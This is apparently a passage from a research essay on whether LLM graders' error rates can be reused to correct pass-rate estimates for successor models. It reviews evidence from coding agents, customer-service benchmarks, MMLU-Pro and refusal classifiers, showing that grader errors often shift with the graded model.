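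Real models aren't so neatly ordered, and many graders do more than compare a model's answers with their own. Still, the limit mostly held when Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier for models available in 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a pass or fail raised the multiplier, but it still stayed below two when the graded model was stronger than the grader.

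The theorem allows larger savings if grading is much easier than the task. For instance, if the grader makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to ten. A specialised grader trained on plenty of labels might achieve this, as might one that only has to check a solution that was hard to find. Dorner and colleagues also suggest sampling separately from each type of question, though in their tests this rarely raised the multiplier above two.

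The bound doesn't cover plain reuse, which needs no new labels because it assumes that the old error rates still hold. But for a successor that outperforms its grader, cutting the number of labels by more than half requires an assumption like this one, because the grader's verdicts and new labels aren't enough. The theorem is also a problem for people who want every successor labelled, because using a grader would still leave them with at least half the labelling for such a successor.

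### What refusing reuse would cost

A defender of reuse can accept all of this algebra and reply that it only shows what happens if the excess passes are large. When they are small and the true difference is big, the correction helps a lot. In the table, the successor at 0.80 with false acceptance of 0.25 has an uncorrected gain that is eight points too small and a corrected gain that is only 1.4 points too large. A high Youden index also limits the damage. At J = 0.90, the correction enlarges the excess passes by just 11%. Lee and colleagues prove that if the error rates do carry over, the correction has less bias than the raw score once the validation set is large enough. By their formula, a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 needs only a handful of labels for this, and one at 0.60 needs about 30. (Reducing the noise to a useful level takes many more.)

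A lab that insists on fresh labels may also end up with very few of them. If it can collect only 60 labels on the successor at 0.80, the standard error is about four points, even when those labels are combined with unlimited verdicts in the best possible way. Reusing the 400 old labels gives a standard error of 2.6 points, plus any bias from changed error rates. When the squares of the standard error and the bias are added, reuse is more accurate overall if the bias is below about three points, so false acceptance could rise from 0.20 to about 0.30 before reuse lost its advantage. This seems to me the best argument for reuse, because it doesn't require the error rates to be identical.

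If a lab reuses the old error rates, it can't tell from the grader's verdicts whether the resulting bias is one point or thirteen. The reused estimate's standard error of 2.6 points leaves out this bias entirely, whereas the fresh estimate's standard error of four points describes its real uncertainty. The lab could widen its interval to allow for some change in the error rates, but it would need evidence from earlier pairs of models to know by how much.

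Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, propose a compromise for customer-service agents. They call a controlled human study of every candidate "prohibitively slow" and suggest auditing a grader once against verifiable outcomes to learn where it is reliable, then trusting it only there. Their audit supports relying on the grader when agents differ greatly. It preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs whose true success rates were less than ten points apart, but in under 1% of pairs that were far apart. This result is more useful to a lab whose new model is a major improvement than to one choosing between two similar release candidates. They also found that recalibrating the grader didn't transfer to cases outside the data used for it. They recommend a new audit whenever the configuration changes, and they count the underlying model as part of the configuration, so their compromise still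 calls for checking each successor.

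## Do a grader's errors depend on which model wrote the output?

The three positions on reuse differ first on how much a grader's error rates change from one model to the next. We can check this against several recent studies that have both grades and reference labels for outputs from more than one model.

A grader can agree with a benchmark more often on one model's outputs than on another's even if its error rates are the same for both, because agreement also depends on how many of the outputs are good. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a GPT-4.1-mini grader on 2,160 customer-service conversations from two agent models. The grader agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on 49% of the weaker model's airline conversations and 68% of the stronger model's retail ones. Over all the conversations, it passed 98.5% of those that the benchmark passed and 92.3% of those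 that the benchmark failed. If those two rates were the same in both groups, the agreement figures would still be 49% and 68% if the benchmark passed about 45% of the first group and 67% of the second. To tell whether a grader's errors depend on the model, one has to compare its error rates on good and bad outputs separately, preferably on the same tasks.

### False acceptance across 35 coding agents

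Li did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent writes patches for real problems, called issues, in public software projects, and each project's tests check whether the patch works. Li took the patches that 35 publicly released agents had written for the same 250 issues. All the agents used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model work through a command line, so they differed mainly in the model. The weakest agent resolved 20% of the issues and the strongest 78%. Three graders read each issue and patch, without seeing the agent's name or the test results, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. Li used the test result in place of the human label Z.

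Agents fail on different issues, and some issues are harder to grade than others, so comparing a grader's raw error rates across agents could mislead. Suppose ten agents failed the same issue and a grader passed four of their ten patches. If the grader's errors depend only on the issue and on whether the patch works, those four passes are equally likely to fall on any of the ten agents. Li shuffled the agents' names 9,999 times within each group of patches that shared an issue and a test result, and measured how much acceptance rates varied between agents after each shuffle. For all three graders, the real variation was greater than in every shuffle, so the graders' errors depended on which agent wrote the patch, even when the issue and test result were the same.

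The size of the effect matters more than its statistical significance:

| Grader | Median sensitivity | Median false acceptance | Range of false acceptance across agents | Correlation of false acceptance with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.9% | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.8% | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 0.87 |

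The ranges compare raw rates, so they partly reflect the agents failing on different issues. They also include a little sampling noise. Even the strongest agent failed about 56 issues, so the standard error of its false-acceptance rate is at most seven percentage points. A lab that measured GPT-5 mini's false-acceptance rate on one of these agents and applied it to another could be wrong by as much as 80 points.

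For the last column, Li compared how often the graders passed each agent's failed patches with how often they passed other agents' failed patches on the same issues. The column gives the rank correlation between this difference and the agent's success rate, which averages 0.82 (1 would mean that both put the agents in the same order). The graders passed failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also passed more of the stronger agents' working patches, but this increase was smaller, so the Youden index fell as agents improved.

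Rising sensitivity together with rising false acceptance is what the earlier bell-curve example predicts, because a better model's failures include more near misses. Li's other results make that explanation less certain. If near misses were the reason, one might expect failed patches to pass more often on issues that most agents can solve. In fact a failed patch was 38 to 48 points less likely to pass on an issue that every other agent had solved than on one that no other agent had. (This measures how easy the issue was, not how close the patch came to working, so it doesn't rule out near misses.)

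A confident closing message might also explain why the stronger agents' failures were more convincing. Li tested this in a randomised experiment with 21 of the agents and 100 issues, in which the graders saw some patches alone and some with the agent's final message. The message changed false acceptance by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The graders in the main study had seen only the issue and the patch, so whatever made the stronger agents' failures more convincing must have been in the patches.

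### From one version to the next

Li detected a change in the grader's errors in 32 of 60 comparisons between successive versions of an agent, even though successive versions are closer in ability than the best and worst of the 35. The comparisons covered three graders and 20 pairs of versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, or Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which Li chose before collecting the main verdicts. Most pairs differed in the model, and the others in its reasoning effort, its variant or the program around it. In simulations where errors depended only on the issue and the test result, the same method detected a change in about 1% of comparisons.

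The changes mostly favoured the newer version, making its judged gain an average of 6.8 points larger than it would have been with stable error rates. Compression of the real differences took away about four points, so the uncorrected gains were 2.8 points too large on average. Because the two errors partly cancelled, the uncorrected comparisons were fairly accurate, with an average absolute error of 3.8 points.

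The graders' median Youden indices on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38, so a correction that reuses the old version's error rates would enlarge 6.8 points of excess passes to between 18 and 36. Li measured the average error of 19.5 points mentioned earlier after applying this correction, which made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Of the corrected pass rates, 35% fell below 0 or above 1, and the average error would have been higher without a cap on those rates.

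The correction increased the error partly because the graders were weak, so a defender of reuse can fairly object that nobody should apply it with graders this poor. In Li's simulations, it made the average error 1.7 times as large even when the grader's errors did not depend on the agent. With the real verdicts, it made the error 5.2 times as large, more than in any of the 200 simulations, so errors that changed with the agent account for much of the remaining increase.

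The damage also varies a great deal between graders. Li had planned to use a fourth grader, Claude Opus 5.5, but it stopped returning verdicts after grading about 87% of the patches, so Li reports it separately. On the patches that all four graders marked, its average error was 3.5 points without the correction and 5.2 points with it. Its errors also depended on the agent, but reusing the old rates would have added less than two points of error. The average over the other three graders is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a better one.

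Leaving the verdicts uncorrected also risked unsupported claims of improvement. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the graders' verdicts alone showed a statistically significant improvement but the test results did not. For example, all three graders put the gain from Claude Opus 4 to 4.5 at 10 to 16 points, while the tests put it at 4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 8.9. In six of the eight cases the newer version did score higher on the tests, so the verdicts usually identified the better version but overstated the certainty that it was better.

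### A second set of coding agents, and expert labels

After finishing the main study, Li repeated the capability test with the same graders on eight configurations of OpenHands, a different coding agent. The correlation between success rate and false acceptance averaged 0.94. Depending on the grader, failures from the four strongest configurations were accepted 18 to 28 percentage points more often than failures from the four weakest. The pattern is therefore not limited to mini-SWE-agent. However, the follow-up reused the same 250 issues, and it didn't test the transported correction again because it included no pairs of successive versions.

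Li, the study's only author, registered its plans in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm which decisions came before the results. They also can't rerun the analysis, because the code and the individual verdicts are private. Both sets of coding results use software tests where a lab would often use human labels, and tests sometimes fail a good patch or pass a bad one.

AgentRewardBench is closer to the situation in which labs reuse error rates, because human experts labelled the attempts. The part that Li analysed contains 1,106 attempts by four web-browsing agents at 300 tasks, with verdicts from 15 automatic evaluators, 14 of them language models. Using the same kind of shuffle test, and adjusting for the number of tests, Li found that errors depended on the agent for 5 of the 14 language-model evaluators, below the threshold of half that Li had set in advance. This doesn't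 show that the other nine had stable errors, because the test is much less sensitive with four agents than with 35.

The direction was the same as for coding. All 15 evaluators passed failures by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of 5.0 points. They all passed failures by the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, less often, by an average of 6.7 points. Four agents are too few to establish a correlation with capability, and eight of the ten agent comparisons in which Li found a significant change in an evaluator's errors involved Llama. Most evaluators' error rates were close to stable across the other three agents.

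These evaluators separated good attempts from bad ones fairly well, with average Youden indices of 0.55 to 0.67 depending on the kind of task, so they are a fairer test of reuse than the coding graders. Correcting one agent's pass rate with error rates measured on another still raised the average error in comparisons from 4.3 to 6.7 points. In simulations where the evaluators had the same error rates for every agent, the correction left the average error about the same or slightly reduced it. The increase therefore came mainly from differences in error rates between agents. The correction did much less harm here than it did for coding, increasing the error in 58% of the comparisons and reducing it in the rest.

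### Good outputs that a grader fails

The largest changes so far have been in bad outputs that passed, but in one case from Li's third dataset the important change was in good outputs that failed. The dataset uses τ-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and updates a company's database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 155 airline and retail tasks four times, and four graders marked all 1,240 conversations. Every grader's errors depended on which agent it was grading.

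On the retail tasks, Claude's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's. Three graders also put Claude ahead but exaggerated its lead, to between 11 and 21 points. GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1), so a lab that relied on it would have confidently chosen the worse agent.

Li traced much of the reversal to one rule. The company policy tells agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in only 43% of its successful retail conversations. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 32% of those rejections. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's without ever citing the rule. Without the rejections that cite the rule, the counts would be almost equal, at 239 for Claude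 and 236 for GPT-4o. However, the grader might have rejected some of the conversations it failed under this rule for other reasons.

The prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy, so GPT-6 Sol arguably followed its instructions by applying this rule, which the database check ignores. But nobody could have predicted from error rates measured on GPT-4o how often the grader would fail Claude's good conversations. When Li corrected each agent's pass rate with the grader's error rates on the other agent, the comparison became less accurate in all 16 cases, with average errors of 28 points on the airline tasks and 46 on the retail ones. Some Youden indices were as low as 0.11, which made the errors much larger.

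A lab that adjusts for features could count the turns that break the rule, but only if someone had already noticed that those turns mattered. When Li passed a conversation only if at least three of the four graders did, the combined verdict's errors no longer depended detectably on the agent, because GPT-6 Sol's bias ran in the opposite direction to the other graders'. On SWE-bench, the graders shared a bias towards stronger agents, so a majority vote didn't remove it.

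Fiedler's test on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, shows a similar loss of sensitivity with no company policy involved. It imitates reuse closely. Qwen 2.5 7B plays the old model, whose labels the lab already has, and Gemma 3 12B plays the new one. The graders saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and judged whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The label recorded whether the model's final answer was right. With Mistral Large as the grader, the results were as follows, with leads in percentage points:

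| Subject | J on Qwen (old) | J on Gemma (new) | Gemma's true lead | Judged lead | Lead corrected with Qwen's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.52 | 0.40 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Biology | 0.38 | 0.09 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Law | 0.18 | 0.14 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Engineering | 0.45 | 0.34 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |

Biology is the clearest failure. The interval for the corrected lead runs from −49 to −19 points, so all of it has the wrong sign. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also put Gemma 3 behind, by 21.8 points after the correction. Mistral Large's errors on the two models differed mostly in sensitivity. It passed 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's, while its false-acceptance rates differed by about five points. One possible reason is that Gemma more often chose the right option after thin or faulty reasoning. Such an answer would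 be labeled correct, but the grader would fail it.

In the other three subjects, the difference in J between the models was compatible with zero, but the correction made all three comparisons worse. A lab that checked only J would have missed the differences in error rates in mathematics and engineering. In mathematics, the grader's sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma, a statistically significant difference. Fiedler calculates that the mismatch in error rates accounts for about five of the seven points by which the correction underestimated Gemma's score. In engineering, false acceptance was 36% on Gemma and 20% on Qwen.

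Fiedler's study shows that a grader's error rates can differ greatly between two models with similar scores on the same exam. It covers only two small models of similar ability and a few subjects, so it can't show how errors change as models improve, and it doesn't estimate how often reuse fails in general.

### Mistakes that grader and model share

A grader can favour or penalise particular models because of gaps in its own knowledge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the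 same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as graders, with each grader's own answers as the answer key. Every grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. Such a grader passes wrong answers that match its own and fails right answers that don't, as in the extreme case that Dorner and colleagues described. Wrong passes are more common when the graded model is weak, because it makes more errors that the grader could share. Wrong fails outnumber wrong passes when the model is strong enough to answer questions that the grader can't.

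An invented example shows what this does to error rates. Suppose the grader knows the right answer to 80 of 100 questions:

- The old model gets 70 right, 66 of them among the grader's 80. It also gives the same wrong answer as the grader on 10 questions, so its judged score is 76.
- The successor gets 90 right, 78 of them among the grader's 80. It shares 5 wrong answers with the grader, so its judged score is 83.

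The true gain is 20 points, but the judged gain is 7. Sensitivity has fallen from 66/70 (0.94) to 78/90 (0.87). False acceptance has risen from 10/30 (0.33) to 5/10 (0.50), because most of the successor's remaining errors are on questions the grader also gets wrong. Correcting the successor's judged accuracy of 0.83 with the old rates gives 0.81, almost nine points below the true 0.90. The estimate is too low even though the successor's failures pass more often, because the loss of sensitivity affects its 90 correct outputs and the rise in false acceptance affects only its 10 incorrect ones.

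This pattern applies most directly to graders that have to work out the answer themselves. A grader with a reliable answer key doesn't have to, and one that reads an argument may recognise a correct solution that it couldn't have found. Kim and colleagues simulated grading from stored multiple-choice answers, so they didn't test graders that use answer keys or read arguments. They recommend calibrating each pairing of grader and model against true labels, which rules out reusing error rates measured on an earlier model without new calibration.

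They also found that some graders were especially generous to models from their own company. Bodhwani and colleagues measured a similar preference among graders of customer-service agents. Relative to GPT-5.5's scores, Claude Opus 4.8 favored Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Other evidence is mixed. On AgentRewardBench, a Claude evaluator passed Claude's failures more often than other agents' failures, but a Llama evaluator passed Llama's failures less often. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 was much harsher on Gemma 3 than on Qwen. A constant preference for one company's models would matter little to a lab comparing successive models from that company, because it would affect them equally. It would matter if the lab measured error rates on one company's model and applied them to another's.

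### Calibration tested on new agents

If error rates differ between agents, a lab could learn a repair from several agents and hope it works on the next. Bodhwani and colleagues tried two repairs on data from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, covering 25 agent configurations built from 14 models. The first repair weighted conversations by the type of simulated customer to match human ratings better. It raised the rank correlation it was meant to improve from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit it. On customer types left out of the fitting, the correlation fell to 0.68, lower than with no repair. The second repair combined four graders, but it was no better than the best single grader and did worse on agents left out of the fitting.

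These results show that a repair can appear to work on the agents or customers used to build it and then fail on new ones. They don't test the Rogan–Gladen correction, because neither repair used a grader's sensitivity and specificity.

The same study's ranking results are limited evidence on whether a grader's error rates depend on the agent. The main grader's ranking of the 25 configurations correlated at 0.94 with their verified success rates. Among close pairs, those less than ten points apart, it chose the worse agent in 27 of 87 (31%, with an interval of 12% to 50%). Averaging four graders gave the same number of wrong choices. But the verified success rates have standard errors of three to six points, so for some close pairs it is unclear which agent was better. A grader with the same error rates for every agent would also get some close pairs wrong by chance, so the 31% doesn't show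 that this grader's error rates differed between agents.

The most encouraging result for reuse comes from the expert-labelled web tasks. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) studied calibration that estimates how likely an attempt is to have truly succeeded, given an automatic verdict. According to Li's account of this work, the calibrated predictions were closer to the expert labels than the raw verdicts were, even for an agent left out of the fitting. Closeness was measured by the Brier loss, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome.

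This seems to contradict Li's finding, on the same benchmark, that transported corrections increased the error. Both results can be right because they measure different things. Huang's kind of calibration reuses predictive values, and the Brier loss scores predictions about individual attempts. Li reused sensitivity and specificity and scored the resulting comparisons between agents.

For the grader in the first section's table, the two measures can move in opposite directions. If a successor has a true pass rate of 0.80 and the grader's error rates are unchanged, treating each verdict as certain gives a Brier loss of 0.120 and an estimated pass rate of 0.76. Replacing each pass with the old predictive value of 0.82, and each fail with 0.11, lowers the loss to 0.116 because the individual predictions are less overconfident. But it also moves the estimated pass rate to 0.65, much further from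 the truth. Huang's result is therefore good evidence that old labels contain some information about a new agent, but not that a lab can use them to correct the new agent's pass rate.

### Do stronger models' failures pass more often?

For coding patches, graders' errors depended on which model wrote the patch, in both groups of agents that Li tested and for all three graders. The web-browsing results suggest the same, though they come from four agents. On τ-bench, three graders passed the stronger agent's failures 17 to 23 points more often than the weaker agent's on the same tasks, but GPT-6 Sol passed the weaker agent's failures slightly more often. Graders and models also share errors, which is another reason to expect this dependence when a grader works out answers for itself.

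One result from Bodhwani and colleagues appears to show the opposite, but it doesn't tell us whether a failed conversation was more likely to pass when a stronger agent produced it. A language model that rated how satisfied a customer would be overstated the success of weak agents by a wide margin and that of the strongest hardly at all. This result compares average satisfaction with the overall success rate, and the gap between them shrinks as agents improve even if error rates stay fixed, as it does for the grader in the running example.

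The pattern is only an association, because stronger public agents also tend to be newer and differ in developer, style and training, any of which could affect a grader. All the coding evidence comes from the same 250 issues and from graders that read patches without running them. A grader that could run the code might depend less on how convincing a patch looks.

Even if stronger models' failures pass more often, a lab can't tell from this alone whether reusing the old error rates will make a successor's score too high or too low. In the coding comparisons, sensitivity rose along with false acceptance, and both changes made the newer version look better than it was. In the biology test and in GPT-6 Sol's grading of the retail tasks, the stronger model lost more from good outputs the grader failed than it gained from bad ones the grader passed. Subtracting a standard allowance for leniency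 would have reduced the error in the coding comparisons and increased it in the other two cases.

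## Which condition is plausible for which kind of evaluation

What a grader must read strongly affects how much its errors depend on the model it grades. A grader that compares two numbers can ignore nearly every difference in how a new model writes, but one that decides whether a patch works can't ignore any of them. So a lab may be able to reuse old error rates for some evaluations but not others.

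Covariate shift and label shift do little to distinguish these kinds of evaluation, because error rates can change under covariate shift and label shift rarely holds between two models. In practice, a lab either assumes conditional-error invariance overall, assumes it only within groups of outputs that share measured features, or does not reuse the error rates.

### Matching an answer to a reference

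Conditional-error invariance is most plausible when the grader sees a question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. The grader doesn't have to solve the question, so a successor can become far more capable than the grader without its answers becoming harder to check.

Graders that are given reference answers are also accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten language models graded 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, with the correct answers supplied. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the average accuracy was 96.5% and the lowest was 92.7%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the graders' own majority verdict was used as the true label wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed. In *Why Don't You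 Know?* (2026), a grader with reference answers agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question.

High accuracy limits the error from reusing a grader's measured error rates. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both at least 0.95 on the old model and on the successor, neither can change by more than 0.05. The excess passes are then at most five points, J is at least 0.90, and the transported correction is off by at most 5.6 points. The same accuracy keeps the uncorrected pass rate within five points of the true rate, so a lab with such a grader has little need for the correction.

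However, neither study tests invariance. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used answers only from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the agreement figures in *Why Don't You Know?* pool several models. Zhang and Coston come closer. Their grader marked statistical code against a rubric that lists three acceptable procedures, which works much like a short list of reference answers. They validated the grader on six models, then checked it again on newer ones without changing the grader or rubric. On whether the code used an acceptable procedure, the grader agreed with the author who labelled the responses in 104 of 105 cases. That is encouraging, but the sample is small enough that the true disagreement rate could be about 5%, and a single agreement figure doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

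Some older evidence suggests that references also reduce favouritism. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that graders given a reference showed no significant tendency to prefer their own answers. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were wrong passes with every prompt, and they suggest that the grader may have favoured answers from a related model.

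The remaining mistakes are often correct answers that the grader fails. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, counted 66 correct answers that a reference-based grader failed and 5 wrong ones that it passed, out of 624. Most of the 66 occurred where the list of references was incomplete. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader with access to the official answers marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. For 10.8% of all the answers, people accepted the answer and the grader failed it, while for 0.9%, people rejected the answer and the grader passed it. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. A typical mistake was to fail an answer that was right but not very specific.

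A lab that uses references should therefore worry most about sensitivity, which can depend on how a model phrases its correct answers. Exact matching, where a program passes an answer only if its text equals a reference, is the extreme case. In a pilot by Feng and colleagues, it failed 48 of 115 correct answers and passed none of 26 wrong ones. If a grader never passes a wrong answer, the Rogan–Gladen correction reduces to dividing the judged pass rate by the sensitivity, so the reused estimate is

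θ_new × (new sensitivity / old sensitivity).

Exact matching had a sensitivity of 0.58 in the pilot. If a successor wrote shorter answers and the sensitivity rose to 0.70, a correction that still used 0.58 would estimate a true pass rate of 0.70 as 0.84.

Mathematics has the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites an accuracy of only 67% for a standard rule-based checker, which failed mainly on answers algebraically equivalent to the reference but written in another form. A language-model grader should handle such differences better, and a lab can also reduce them by telling every model to give its final answer in a fixed format.

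Fixing the format doesn't help with incomplete references. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a grader marked a correct answer wrong because its references were out of date. A newer model is more likely to know the current answer, so the grader's sensitivity could fall from one model to the next simply because the benchmark has aged.

### Judging correctness without a reference

Without a reference, the grader sees the question and the answer, usually with some reasoning, and has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much harder this is. On the same set of items, a grader with the reference answer had a balanced accuracy of 0.919. With relevant background knowledge instead it reached 0.852, and with neither it managed only 0.645. (The first figure partly reflects the test's design, since a correct answer there repeats the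 reference.)

Because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, these figures correspond to a J of 0.84, 0.70 and 0.29. A one-point excess of passes would make the transported correction wrong by 1.2 points with the reference and by 3.4 points with neither aid. So even if error rates changed equally with and without a reference, reusing the old ones would cause a much larger error without it.

They probably don't change equally, because wrong answers from better models can be harder to catch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one. Three small language models graded each answer, first without its explanation and then with it. Some of the answers were to grade-school maths problems and came from two successive training stages of one model, Tulu 3.1 8B. After seeing the explanations,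 the graders rejected 72% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted from the earlier stage, but only 60% of those from the later stage, which added training on preferences between responses. Among wrong answers that the graders had at first accepted, false acceptance therefore rose from 28% to 40%.

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models on five benchmarks and found that the most accurate models tended to give the least helpful explanations. Most of the gap came from wrong answers. The graders were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so a stronger grader might have caught more.

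This kind of grading will probably fail once the successor becomes more capable than the grader, and the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues measured support that, but it can also fail sooner. In Fiedler's biology test, the grader was far larger than either of the two models it graded, and its sensitivity still differed by 24 points between them. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also casts doubt on a simple capability threshold. It separates questions that the grader could answer itself from those it couldn't, and concludes that the mix of right and wrong answers influenced the results more than the grader's ability did.

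Some graders have source documents instead of a reference answer. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), models answered from material that contained an induced false claim, and graders had to flag the answers that adopted it. Their flags were correct 89% to 94% of the time on GPT's answers and 78% to 80% of the time on Grok's. This gap does not establish that invariance fails, because these are predictive values, which would also differ if GPT adopted the false claim more often. The false alarms are more informative. Of 209 apparent false alarms, 176 were on answers that noted a conflict in the material, refused, or called the material insufficient. A successor that gave such answers more often would probably attract more false alarms, but a lab could count these answers and adjust for them.

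For ordinary questions, no short list of features seems likely to work, because the grader's accuracy depends on whether it can detect the flaw in a particular argument. None of the three conditions justifies reusing the measured error rates here. A lab would do better to collect reference answers, which it can use for every later model.

### Deciding whether an agent completed a task

A grader of agents usually sees the instructions and a log of the agent's actions. In the coding and customer-service results above, the grader's errors clearly depended on the agent, and reusing old error rates usually made comparisons worse. These effects were weaker in the web-browsing results, especially among the three agents other than Llama.

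Even the covariate shift condition fails if the log omits the fact that decides the label, as in the earlier refund example. Adjusting for features of the log can't correct for this, because the missing fact isn't among them.

However, the lab can make conditional-error invariance more plausible by letting the grader query the database or run the project's tests. The grader then only has to compare the final state with the required one, which is much like matching a reference. The main remaining risk is that a successor finds an acceptable solution that the check doesn't recognise, just as a correct answer may be missing from a list of references. This argument rests on the similarity to reference matching, because Li's coding graders read patches without running them.

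### Preferring one open-ended response to another

In preference grading, the grader compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Z = 1 means people prefer the evaluated model's response to its opponent's. Graders often favour longer responses and particular styles, so a successor that writes differently can win more of the grader's comparisons without winning more human votes.

Error rates also depend on how many comparisons are close, so they would change even if graders had no such preferences. As a successor's lead over a fixed set of opponents grows, fewer comparisons are close, and the grader should disagree with people less often. Conditional-error invariance is therefore implausible, and splitting the responses by length wouldn't restore it.

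ANCHOR's assumption is more defensible because it adjusts for both the measured features and the difference in human score. Its results on Chatbot Arena are decent support for reusing old human votes to find a new model's approximate rank, but not for estimating the model's win rate precisely.

Giving the grader a reference response isn't a simple solution. When *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested this on 310 summaries, the reference led the grader to mark more correct sentences as wrong. The increase was within noise under one scoring method and only just significant under a stricter one, so the evidence is weak. The effect is plausible, though, because a good summary can differ from the reference in many ways. A successor that summarises differently but equally well could lose marks for the difference.

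### Classifying refusals and harmful content

Refusals, harmful content and rare behaviours are easier to handle if Z = 1 means that an output shows the behaviour the lab is counting and V = 1 means that the grader flags it. Sensitivity is then the share of real cases that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate, 1 − q0, is the share of other outputs that it flags.

Conditional-error invariance is plausible for refusals if they all take the form of a flat "I can't help with that", which reads much the same from any model, but many refusals are less direct. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested classifiers on 200 responses from 32 models. Searching for stock phrases found only 53 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the others used indirect wording, and it wrongly flagged 4 of the 106 other responses. If a successor's refusals used the stock phrases half as often as these models' did,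 correcting its results with the old error rates would give an estimated refusal rate of 19% when the true rate was 40%.

The trained classifier chosen for that study correctly identified 93% of the refusals and 88% of the non-refusals. But the test included about six responses per model, too few to show whether the classifier's errors differed between models.

Some researchers already practise plain reuse here. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) describes a refusal classifier trained on labelled responses from Qwen and then applied to every model in the study. The researchers chose not to retrain it for each model because they wanted a single criterion for refusal, and they concede that differences in phrasing may affect its sensitivity. A single criterion is a good aim, but sharing a classifier doesn't achieve it if the classifier recognises one model's refusals better than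 another's.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence broken down by model. In *The Alignment Veto*, they asked 26 models about cultural values in the Middle East and North Africa, and detected refusals with a phrase search and a small language model, Gemma 3 4B. Three people reviewed 500 of the responses flagged as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer. For example, a model would say it had no survey data and then give a number.

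Zahraei and colleagues checked a rule-based screen against the reviewers' labels, then used it to relabel such responses from all 26 models. They measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. Relabeling reduced this gap from 20.5 points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. Both models tend to write long, hedged, off-topic responses. The gap was stable or grew slightly for the other 24.

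So a grader that seems adequate for most models can be badly wrong about one that answers in an unusual way. The stable gaps are weaker evidence that the error rates were the same for the other 24 models, because mistakes that inflate both refusal rates equally don't change the gap between them. The reviewers also looked only at responses that the grader had flagged, so they couldn't measure how many refusals it missed.

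*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) points to a similar problem with responses that ask for clarification, or that state a limitation and then give partial help. The classifier WildGuard labelled ambiguous cases like these as refusals, while the human annotators were divided.

It is reasonable to assume that the grader's error rates stay the same within each form of response, such as flat refusals, hedged answers and partial help. But someone has to classify each response by form, and if the lab uses another language model for this, that model's errors may vary too.

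With harmful content, style alone can change the verdict. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The share of harmful responses that each classifier missed nevertheless changed:

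| Classifier | Missed in the original | Missed as bullet points | Missed as a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% |
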